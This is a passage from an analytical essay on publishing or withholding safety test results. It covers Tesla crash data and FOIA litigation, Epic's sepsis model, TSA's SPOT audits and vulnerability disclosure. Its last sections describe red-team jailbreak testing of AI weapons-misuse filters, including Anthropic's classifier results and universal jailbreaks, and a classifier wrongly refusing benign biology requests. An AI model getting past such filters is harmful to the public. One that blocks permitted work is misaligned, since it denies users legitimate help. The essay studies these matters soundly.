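The increase is based on only 96 deployments. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 4% increase to a 143% increase, so the data are compatible with almost no effect. Whitfield also fitted a statistical model, in which the odds of a deployment were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer. But in the same model, cars driven further were less likely to crash, which he took as a possible sign that even the complete records were inaccurate. His report states that the company is "not in a position to judge the trustworthiness of the data per se".

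Another problem is that NHTSA studied only cars that eventually received Autopilot, so a car scrapped after an earlier crash would not appear in the data. Leaving out such crashes makes the earlier period look safer and Autosteer look worse. Other features could make Autosteer look better, because Tesla turned on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, and some of the early miles came before those features too. Whitfield suggested comparing the cars with Teslas of the same model and year that never had Autopilot, but NHTSA hadn't asked for data on them.

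All these rates also include miles when the driver wasn't using Autosteer, so although the reanalysis discredits the 40% figure, it doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes. In insurance records, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

Tesla replied that Whitfield's data covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had driven on Autopilot by then. That is a good reason not to judge the cars of 2019 by either figure, but it doesn't support the 40% estimate. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that the episode was "not scandalous" and that an overworked agency had done a rough calculation that people took too seriously. If he is right, the agency could have prevented most of the trouble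 by stating that only 13% of the cars had complete mileage data.

### The Washington Post's lawsuit

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a driver aid was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Tesla files about 85% of these reports, nearly 4,000 so far, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. Tesla executives object that the reports make the company's record look worse than it is (NPR, 2025). They have a point, because manufacturers don't have to report how far their cars drive, and Electrek believes Teslas cover more miles on driver aids than any other make.

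Tesla's crash reports go to NHTSA in full, but the public sees a redacted version. The Washington Post sued for the missing details, including the software version in each car and the description of each crash. In June 2025 Tesla told the court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* adds that Tesla feared rivals could work out how many crashes involved each system.

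In March 2026 the judge partly agreed, ruling that Tesla's version data and crash descriptions are confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the rest of the ruling. The judge was not satisfied that releasing data on the conditions in which Tesla's systems are meant to operate would cause such harm, and he held that NHTSA had wrongly redacted information from other manufacturers. He left the question of crash locations open because he wanted to know more about the effect on people's privacy.

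Tesla faced an easier legal test than it had against Whitfield. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about supermarket sales data, that companies no longer had to show that disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm for their information to count as confidential. The main question now is whether the company normally keeps the information private, although the agency must also show that releasing it would foreseeably do harm. The Post pointed out that Tesla owners can see their own car's data on its screen or in an app, but the judge thought the combined data on all the cars could still be confidential. He also gave weight to NHTSA's history of granting Tesla's confidentiality requests, because Tesla had come to rely on it. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since an agency that grants such requests too readily makes later grants harder to challenge.

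In May 2026, Tesla lifted its confidentiality claim on descriptions of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, Electrek reported. Doing so doesn't contradict what Tesla told the court, because a rival would learn less from 17 crashes than from thousands. But by Electrek's count, Tesla redacts the description in 99.9% of its filings, while General Motors, Ford and Toyota redact almost none. If the descriptions revealed much that was commercially valuable, those companies would presumably redact theirs too.

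A regulator can also use evidence that the public never sees. According to NPR, the crash reports helped NHTSA build its case for a recall of Autopilot. NHTSA concluded that the system's insufficient controls could lead to avoidable crashes. Such use is probably the best argument for confidential reporting, though it depends on companies reporting fully and on time. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was auditing the company because many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crash.

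### Tesla's statistics and Waymo's

While its lawyers were defending the redactions, Tesla was publishing favourable statistics about Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver aid, which still requires constant supervision. Its finance chief reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk showed a chart with a claimed figure of 85% fewer crashes. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims. The senators relied heavily on a Reuters investigation.

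Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which is a broader category. If airbags go off in half of those crashes, a Tesla as safe as the average car would seem to crash half as often. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features.

The senators had two further complaints. First, Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, compared with 30 seconds under NHTSA's reporting rule. Tesla therefore leaves out a crash if the driver took control ten seconds before impact to escape a dangerous manoeuvre, though the longer window will include some crashes that the system had nothing to do with. Second, Tesla collects its data automatically over the air, so it may receive nothing from a car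 whose communications equipment is destroyed, which is most likely in the worst crashes. All four choices probably favour Tesla, but nobody can say by how much without the underlying data.

Waymo, whose taxis have no driver, publishes much more. Its website gives the miles driven in each city and lets visitors download its crash data. The enthusiast site Torque News points out that readers of Waymo's crash reports can see when another driver ran a red light, whereas Tesla's redactions had hidden such details. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

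Publication has made it easier to criticise Waymo's claims. Waymo's staff made the comparison, and they had to estimate how many human crashes never reach police records. Their human benchmark also includes many older cars, as Tesla's does. Deaths are especially hard to compare because they are rare. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. This is the rule of three again, applied to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

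Crash rates also miss other kinds of harm. Markey and Blumenthal cite a report in which officials said that five Waymos had blocked emergency workers during a shooting, and they want companies to report such incidents too. Their letter also cites a January 2026 Bloomberg article in which David Zipper argued that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Waymo has provided good enough evidence to support a serious argument about that question, but Tesla has not.

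In 2022 Waymo sued California's vehicle licensing agency to stop it from releasing details of how Waymo's cars handle emergencies, steep hills and tunnels, and a judge sided with the company. Waymo is evidently willing to publish how often its cars crash, but not how they work.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which makes the medical records software used in many American hospitals, added a sepsis alarm that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, though Epic had not published the details of the model behind it or a full validation study.

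Epic told its customers that the model had an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. It would be 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

The first large independent test of Epic's sepsis model came from the University of Michigan's hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 18% of all stays. Sepsis occurred in only 12% of the flagged stays, compared with 7% of all stays.

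Much of the gap may come from how the two sides defined sepsis. Epic had trained the model partly on billing codes and on signs that doctors had begun treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A model trained on doctors' actions can score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, but it is then of little use as a warning. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to their own hospital, as it advised customers to do. The objection is reasonable, but it means that a hospital should not have expected Epic's published figures to apply to its own patients.

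Epic redesigned the model. In October 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that the company had changed the data the model used and its definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients. Wong's figures therefore don't measure how well the current version works. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues published another test of the original version, using Michigan patients from 2018 to 2020. When they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the area under the curve was about 0.62. When they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Any test of the new version would need to separate scores from before and after doctors suspected sepsis, because a single accuracy figure can obscure the difference.

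### What a rival could learn

Wong's team could test Epic's alarm using its scores and the patients' records, without needing to see the code or learning how to build an alarm themselves. The commercial case for secrecy depends heavily on which kind of data a company wants to protect.

| Data | What a rival could learn | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures and total use | How well the product works, and how much people use it | Whether the headline claim is true |
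| Failures and use for each version | Which changes helped | Whether an update made the product more dangerous |
| A description of each failure | Where the product struggles | Whether the product was at fault |
| Code, alert thresholds and sensor logs | How to build it | Little, without expert help |

Tesla's argument is strongest for the second row. Suppose it tries ten changes to its steering software and only one reduces crashes. If the results are public, a rival that can tell what changed in each version can copy the successful change and skip the other nine without paying for the tests. Tesla then has less reason to run them. Publishing results may also make the company that monitors its products most closely look worse than careless rivals, because it finds more of its own failures.

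The argument is much weaker for the first row. The Autosteer data consisted mainly of mileages and airbag deployments, which could show a rival how often Teslas crashed but not how to make a car steer. Bad figures might have reduced Tesla's sales, but the exemption wasn't meant to prevent that kind of loss. In 1983 a federal appeals court in Washington held that competitive harm means harm from rivals using the information, not from embarrassing publicity or unhappy customers. If lost sales counted as competitive harm, a company would have the best legal case for secrecy when its product was most dangerous.

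Outcome data can sometimes reveal a product's design. If Epic published millions of patient records with the score its model gave each one, a competitor could train a copy of the model without seeing the code. It could not do that with only the error rates, the alert threshold and the number of patients tested. Trade secret exemptions in AI laws raise the same problem, since a table of every request and a filter's response to it reveals much more than a count of the filter's mistakes.

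The commercial value of test data also fades. In December 2017 a Tesla engineer told the court that the Autosteer data could reveal proprietary secrets. In early 2019 the company dismissed the same data as a tiny fraction of the miles its cars had driven. Both statements could be true, because Tesla had updated its software several times in between. If the data lose their value that quickly, Tesla would lose little by releasing figures for each software version a year or two after replacing it.

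## Test results withheld for security reasons

Tesla feared that competitors would learn from its crash data. Airport security agencies, and companies that try to stop people from using AI models to make weapons, fear something more serious, that somebody will read about a gap in a safeguard and exploit it. The victims of such an attack would be passengers and bystanders who had no say in the decision to publish.

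### How a test report can help an attacker

Suppose an airport scanner is tested on ten types of hidden weapon and finds 99% of each of the first nine but only 59% of the tenth, for an average of 95%. An attacker who knows nothing about the results and picks a type at random has a 5% chance of getting through. One who has read the published results for each type will pick the tenth and have a 41% chance, about eight times as high.

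Overall figures can help an attacker too. In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results showing that undercover investigators had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The leak didn't reveal how they had done it, but it gave anyone deterred by the screeners less reason to be. Security agencies also argue that details that are harmless separately can help an attacker when combined. Someone who knows which airports took part in a test, and which have since replaced their equipment, may be able to work out where the weakness remains.

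Wrongly publishing a report is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding one, because an agency can release a withheld report later but can't take back a published one. When lives are at stake, that is a good reason to withhold a report in doubtful cases.

But secrecy can also lead to deaths. If a safeguard doesn't work and nobody outside the agency can tell, the agency may keep paying for it for years instead of buying one that does, which also helps attackers.

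### Kerckhoffs's principle

Military cryptographers faced this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, listed six requirements for an army's ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and its capture by the enemy should do no harm. Only the key, the setting that the sender and receiver share, has to stay secret. Thousands of people know how an army's cipher works, and one of them will eventually lose or sell it. The army needs years to replace the whole system but can change the key in an afternoon.

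Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about designing safeguards, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to publish everything about them. Random searches follow the principle. If an airport announces that it searches one passenger in twenty, a smuggler still can't tell whether he will be searched, because the random choice stays secret, like a key. A list of suspicious behaviours has no equivalent of a key, so once attackers have the list, the agency can only write a new one and retrain its staff. The principle implies that such a list is a poor safeguard, since it will probably leak, but doesn't settle whether an agency that already relies on one should publish it.

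### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that each group was right about its own work. In his model, whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, including the designers and users of the safeguard.

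| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Publish, as open-source programmers do | Share with selected defenders, as banks do with warnings about fraud |
| Helps defenders little | Publication makes little difference | Keep secret, as armies do with battle plans |

Where a safeguard belongs in the table depends largely on how often people attack it. A pit covered with leaves will catch the first intruder, but everyone who sees him fall will walk round it. Swire therefore considers how well the safeguard stops a first attack, how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and how much defenders can change the safeguard between attacks.

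Secrecy hides a gap for longer when fewer people attack the system. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a gap, the chance that it is still unknown after n attempts is 0.999^n, which is 98% after 20 attempts and less than 1% after 5,000. Thousands of people probe popular software every day, so hiding its flaws achieves little, but few people try to blow up aircraft, so a gap at an airport may stay hidden for much longer. It may still be found sooner than the number of real attacks suggests. In 2002 Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then students at MIT, pointed out that terrorists could rehearse by taking ordinary flights unarmed and noting which of them the screeners picked out.

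Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn AI researchers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) not to assume that publication favours defenders just because it often does in software security. A programmer who learns of a flaw can usually write a patch and send it to every user. But if researchers publish a method for imitating voices, nobody can send out a patch that stops people from trusting a voice they recognise. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They also ask whether a defence exists, whether publication would lead more people to work on one, and how easily the defence would reach everyone who needed it.

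Whether to withhold a test result that reveals a flaw in a safeguard depends mostly on whether attackers can find the flaw anyway, whether defenders can fix it, and how quickly. Secrecy makes the most sense if the flaw is hard to find and slow to fix. If it is hard to find but quick to fix, defenders can fix it first and publish afterwards. If it is easy to find and slow to fix, secrecy mainly keeps the public from taking other precautions.

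All of this assumes that the safeguard works apart from its flaws. The US government spent about $900 million on an airport safeguard without establishing that it worked.

### Watching passengers for signs of fear

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. Officers worked in pairs, watching the checkpoint queue and giving passengers points for behaviour they took as a sign of stress, fear or deception. A passenger with enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and some casual questions, which took 13 minutes on average. Officers called the police if the passenger then reached a higher threshold, or if they found something such as a forged passport.

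TSA tried SPOT at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but only to see whether it was practical. In fiscal year 2007, TSA sent officers to 42 airports, although nobody had tested whether the points identified dangerous people. By 2012 there were about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. The cost comes from *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress.

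The department hired a contractor in 2007 to validate SPOT, and the results arrived in April 2011. The contractor had compared 23,265 passengers whom officers selected using SPOT's points with 71,589 selected at random, at 43 airports over 11 months. Terrorists are too rare to count, so the study counted forged documents, prohibited or illegal items, and arrests. That month Larry Willis, who managed the research for the department, told a House subcommittee that SPOT was nine times as likely as random screening to identify a high-risk traveller.

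The department had also asked 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals to review the study's methods, and they met for one day. TSA withheld the list of behaviours, the data and the full final report from them for security reasons. Several felt this hampered their work. TSA answered that the reviewers were there to judge the method and didn't need the rest.

### What the auditors found

GAO did get the data, and its audit in November 2013 found faults in almost every part of the comparison.

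The contractor had proposed a sample drawn from 143 airports. TSA instead used 43 whose local officials had decided to take part, and it let airport managers choose which checkpoints would select passengers at random, and when. It started with 24 airports and added 18 more after seven months, when it realised it had too few randomly chosen passengers. As a result, 61% of the random group passed through between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the SPOT group. Different people fly in summer, so the two groups differed partly because of the season.

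The officers also knew how each passenger had been selected. They may have searched the random group less carefully because they expected to find less. One of the 12 outside reviewers suggested that some officers could have selected the passengers and others searched them.

The comparison of arrests had a subtler fault. SPOT passengers began their searches with enough points to have been picked out, while randomly chosen passengers began with few or none. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so a SPOT passenger who fidgeted during the search might reach that total when a random passenger who fidgeted just as much would not. Once called, the police could make an arrest for something a bag search wouldn't find. Most of the arrests in the SPOT group were for reasons such as outstanding warrants, drunkenness or suspected illegal entry, while every arrest in the random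 group involved forged documents or prohibited or illegal items.

The contractor checked on only 17 of the 43 airports, and reached nine of those in the last two months. At one, officers chose "random" passengers by calling out a number, such as seven, and stopping the seventh person. At some airports, staff excluded groups of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. These people were probably low-risk, so this error would have made the random group look more dangerous and SPOT look less effective.

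In a second part of the study, the contractor examined individual behaviours, using records of 247,630 passengers whom officers had picked out since 2006. It reported that 14 of 41 behaviours were more common among passengers who turned out to be high-risk. When GAO analysed all the records together, it found 18 such behaviours, but it also found 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk. The contractor hadn't reported any of the second kind.

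This evidence is less damning than it sounds. Everyone in the records had already scored enough points for a search, so a passenger who didn't show a particular behaviour must usually have shown others instead. A behaviour could therefore appear to make detection worse just because it was a weaker sign than the rest. The records were also poor, because officers learned 94 signs but the database had room for only eight behaviours and six signs of deception per passenger. GAO concluded that the data could not show whether the behaviours identified threats.

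Other evidence was discouraging. GAO reviewed four analyses covering more than 400 studies, in which people trying to detect lies from behaviour were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Aviation Security* (Lord, 2013), testimony to Congress by the GAO director responsible for the audit, covers the roughly 61,000 passengers whom officers picked out at 49 airports over two years. Officers referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those picked out. The database's arrest categories included drugs, warrants and undeclared currency, but not terrorism. Other agencies had received 50 to 60 cases to check for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely if ever learned what they found.

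### The department's reply

GAO recommended that TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had scientific evidence for the method, and the department refused. It objected that most research on lying doesn't resemble an airport. This is a fair point, because a volunteer who lies to a psychologist has much less to fear than someone carrying a bomb. The department added that studies of lie detection were a poor guide to SPOT, which was designed only to notice fear or stress and send people for a closer search. It also argued that airport security works in layers, and that removing one might weaken the others.

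GAO answered that some of the studies did involve high stakes, including police interviews with an accused murderer. TSA's own strategic plan described the aim as finding people who intended to do harm. TSA had never measured what SPOT added to the other layers of security, the metal detectors and scanners, so nobody knew what effect removing it would have.

TSA's secrecy had made it very difficult for anyone independent to confirm that SPOT worked, which weakened some of the department's other arguments. The department said the outside reviewers had agreed that SPOT was substantially better than random screening, but those reviewers hadn't seen the data or the final report. It said it had supportive research of its own, which it had kept out of academic journals for security reasons, so other scientists had never reviewed it. It also cited a 2013 RAND Corporation report to support behaviour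 detection, but RAND had declined to judge SPOT because information about the programme wasn't public.

### What the secret version contained

GAO wrote two versions of its audit. The public version left out details of the behaviours, the validation study's findings and the differences between officers, because TSA and the department considered some of the material sensitive. It still stated that SPOT had been 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome. The American Civil Liberties Union later obtained the sensitive version through a freedom-of-information case, with some passages blacked out.

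In a footnote to that version, GAO matches the figures to the outcomes.

| Outcome | How many times as likely with SPOT as with random selection |
|---|---|
| Forged documents | 4 |
| Serious prohibited or illegal items | 5 |
| Arrest | 52 |
| Any of these | 9 |

The figure of 52 is for arrests, the outcome that the unequal starting points distorted. The department's headline figure of nine also includes arrests. Without them, SPOT's advantage was a factor of four or five, and the officers in the study knew which passengers they were supposed to find suspicious.

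According to another footnote, the random group had nine arrests, or about 1 per 8,000 passengers. A rate 52 times as high implies about 150 arrests in the SPOT group. If chance were the only source of error, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 27 to 102. A larger study with the same design would have narrowed this interval, but its estimate would still have been wrong.

GAO calculated how much more likely SPOT passengers were to meet a police officer, but that ratio, the number readers most need, is still blacked out. If the head start in points had made them ten times as likely to meet one, correcting for it would reduce the 52 to about 5, in line with the other outcomes. It is hard to see how publishing this ratio from a 2010 study could help anyone get a bomb onto an aircraft.

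Some other differences between the two main texts are just as hard to justify. The public version describes a study of a similar programme "in another country". In the sensitive version, GAO names the United Kingdom and adds that officers there were eight times as likely to follow up on passengers chosen for their behaviour as on those chosen at random. Both versions report that the difference vanished once the researchers compared passengers of similar appearance, and that the researchers attributed the original result largely to profiling. TSA also blacked out the time an officer needs to observe a passenger, although the public version had already given it as less than 30 seconds.

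TSA had a better case for hiding the behaviours themselves, because a terrorist could practise avoiding them. Practice may not always work, since someone can decide not to fidget but may be unable to stop sweating. If the signs are involuntary, as TSA's theory of fear and stress suggests, publishing them should do limited harm. If people can suppress them, the programme depends on keeping secret a list that 3,000 officers have to memorise. The Intercept published the checklist of behaviours in March 2015.

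### 178 sources

In March 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence for behaviour detection. TSA cut its list of behavioural signs from 94 to 36 and hired a contractor to search for research that supported them. In 2017, TSA gave GAO 178 sources.

Techdirt's *There Is Simply No Scientific Backing For TSA's Behavioral Detection Program* quotes the auditors' breakdown of the sources TSA cited for the program's 36 behavioral signs. News and opinion pieces made up 137 of the sources, and another 21 were reviews of other studies. Four of the news articles were eyewitness accounts of the same suicide bombing in Israel. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited to support, and those three covered 8 of the 36 signs. TSA cited 105 sources for the idea that attackers try to conceal their normal appearance,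 but none was original research of an acceptable standard.

The department replied that its officers couldn't ignore common sense, whether or not anyone had tested it, and gave the example of a person with exposed wires or electrical switches on their body. The auditors agreed with that example. But common sense is not much help with other items on the list, which asked officers to assess how a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are.

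TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers to ordinary screening. Officials told GAO that its recommendation was one of several reasons for cutting the number of officers. Earlier publication might not have ended the programme sooner, since SPOT continued for more than three years after the 2013 audit. But TSA was spending about $200 million a year on it, and for two and a half years after the validation study the public had a headline figure of nine and almost no way to check it.

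### Sorting a test report by danger

The parts of a test report differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker, but agencies often treat the report as something they must publish or withhold whole.

| Part of the report | What an attacker learns | What a critic learns | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests, testers' skill and hours, how they chose the cases, overall error rates | Whether an attempt is worth making | Whether the evidence supports the claim | Usually at once |
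| Alert thresholds and designs | What to practise against | Why the safeguard makes its errors | After the agency replaces them, if at all |
| Specific failures | What to do | Whether the failures are serious, and whether a repair works | After the repair, if at all |

Most of the case against SPOT's validation study required only the information in the first row. An outsider could have made that part of the case in 2011 from a few pages giving the number of passengers in each group by month, how TSA chose the airports, whether the officers knew who was in which group, and whether both groups were equally likely to meet the police. None of this would reveal which behaviours officers treated as suspicious. Only the reanalysis of individual behaviours required the secret list, and an agency can give that work to reviewers who keep the material confidential.

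Overall error rates are the most debatable item in the first row. Publishing a failure rate of 67 in 70 invites attempts, and an agency that can't retrain its screeners for six months has a reasonable argument for waiting that long. But it shouldn't decide case by case. If it publishes good rates promptly and delays bad ones, attackers can infer from any delay that the rate is bad, just as buyers draw conclusions from a company's silence. Publishing every rate after the same interval prevents both this inference and selective publication.

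In the scanner example, an attacker learns little from the overall rate of 95%, but could use the 59% rate for one type of weapon to decide what to carry. Agencies should therefore withhold rates for narrow categories, along with the specific failures, until someone has fixed the problem. They can still publish the number of categories tested and state that the results for one were much worse than for the others, without naming it.

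### Publishing after the repair

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a well-established way for software companies and researchers to handle newly discovered security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the company and sets a date for publication. The company writes a patch and sends it to users, and then the researcher publishes the details so that others can check the repair and avoid the same mistake.

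Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team allows only seven days for a fix, because secrecy then protects almost nobody. In 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline falls. The technical details stay private, but the public knows that a problem exists and how long the company has had to fix it.

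The value of waiting depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose attackers would discover a flaw on their own after 200 days. The table shows how many days they could use it.

| | Repair takes 30 days | Repair takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 30 | 730 |
| Publish after 90 days | 0 | 640 |
| Publish after the repair | 0 | 530 |

If the company works equally fast with or without a deadline, as in these figures, waiting for the repair is never worse. But researchers adopted deadlines because many companies worked more slowly without them. In the right-hand column, publishing after 90 days adds 110 days of exposure compared with waiting. The deadline would leave people safer overall if it made the company finish more than 110 days sooner.

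Airports are closer to the right-hand column than software is. Scanners have to be replaced physically, and retraining thousands of officers takes months. A fixed 90-day deadline would often be too short, though an agency could still announce that a problem exists and commit to a date. SPOT doesn't fit in the table because its main problem was a lack of evidence that it worked, which TSA could not have fixed by keeping it secret.

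### Filters against AI misuse

Some AI developers run filters that look for requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, and several publish tests of them. When the model runs on the developer's own computers, these filters are more like popular software than airport security, because anyone with an account can try repeatedly to get past them, see at once whether each attempt worked, and tell others. Developers can ban these users, but they can open new accounts. Attackers will therefore discover roughly how good a filter is whatever the developer publishes. A repair also reaches every user as soon as the developer installs it. Both facts favour publishing overall error rates promptly and specific failures after a delay.

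Repairs to these filters are less certain than most software patches. A developer may block the exact wording a tester used but miss similar wordings, so it needs to test variations before it calls the problem fixed. The tester's approach may also work against other companies' models. If so, the developer should warn those companies privately and give them time to respond, as a researcher who finds a flaw in shared software has to tell every company that uses it.

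If people can download a model, flawed copies will stay in use even after the developer improves the next version, so there may never be a safe date for publishing the details. The developer can still test the model before release and publish the overall results then, with a plain statement that it can't repair copies afterwards. At that stage, the decision whether to release the model may be the only safeguard the developer still controls.

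When a filter fails a test, the record contains the wording that got past it, which becomes much less useful to attackers once the developer has blocked it and similar wording. The record also contains the model's answer. If that answer is a working method for making a nerve agent, it will still be unsafe to publish after the filter is fixed. Developers can report how many such answers testers obtained and how experts graded them, while keeping the answers secret permanently. They may also need to withhold the questions, since a well-chosen set can show a novice which steps are difficult.

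A developer can withhold the methods that defeated its filter and still publish a good deal. For example, it could report that 40 testers with graduate training in biology spent 2,000 hours trying to defeat the filter and found six ways to do so, five of which it has since blocked. It could add that the filter missed 2% of 5,000 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. Critics could then ask whether 40 biologists were the right testers and what the developer is doing about the sixth method. Attackers would learn that skilled people needed more than 300 hours on average for each success, which might well deter them. Publishing a figure of three hours would encourage them, but they could have discovered that weakness themselves in an afternoon.

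## What AI developers publish about safeguards against weapons misuse

An AI developer that wants to release a model can argue that the model isn't capable enough to help anyone make a weapon, or that safeguards will stop it from helping. The leading developers relied on the first argument until May 2025. By that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said that their most capable models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. Their case for release now depended on safeguards, mainly filters that block dangerous answers.

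Models have since become more capable. In its June 2026 system card for two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September the company said its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could not "make that same assurance" about its current ones.

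### From the test to the system card

Before a release, a developer's staff and outside testers attack the filters, and the developer decides which results go into the system card. A system card covers a new model, or sometimes two released together. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports, in which it estimates the danger from all its models together. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) says that Anthropic promised a report every three to six months. System cards can rely on these reports. For example, the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 cites the August risk report to explain one of its risk ratings. A mistake in a risk report can therefore spread to later system cards.

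A reader of such documents needs to know four things to judge whether a filter prevents harm: how often it fails when skilled people attack it, how often it refuses harmless requests, what the model could do without it, and whether it examines all the traffic. Developers publish most about the first two.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are AI models that check what the user asks and what the main model answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written description of allowed and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Anthropic published an improved design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

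| Version | Test | Result under attack | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours, ten forbidden questions | No universal jailbreak | Too many for practical use |
| Revised version, early 2025 | 10,000 artificial attacks | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without the filters | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, eight forbidden questions | Four people got all eight answered, one of them with a universal jailbreak | Not part of the test |
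| New design, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours of red teaming | No universal jailbreak | 0.05% of real traffic |

The best-known result is probably the 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but it came from a prototype that refused too much to be useful. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a different version, so the two figures don't describe the same filter. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, somebody found a universal jailbreak after a week and a similar number of hours of testing.

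The 2026 result is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the new filter were no better than the old one, and testers found universal jailbreaks at random at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. By the rule of three, 1,700 hours without a success is compatible with a rate as high as one per 570 hours. The testers' skill matters too. Britain's AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's testing, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

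The refusal figures suggest a real improvement. In 10 million requests, 0.38 percentage points is 38,000 extra refusals and 0.05% is 5,000, though the two measures are not quite the same. But both are averages over all requests to Claude, most of which have nothing to do with biology. If 1 request in 500 concerned biology and all the wrongful refusals fell on those, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter wrongly refused a quarter of those requests.

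Biologists apparently had trouble with Fable 5. In a post about the model's biology safeguards, Anthropic said it had rewritten the description of forbidden content and retrained the classifier, which would now trigger on "many fewer benign biology-related requests" than at launch. It said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve both good and bad purposes. The post illustrated the change with a diagram but didn't give figures for how often the classifier flags benign requests or how often it misses content it should catch. With both figures, readers could have seen how much protection Anthropic gave up for the convenience.

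### What the model could do without the filter

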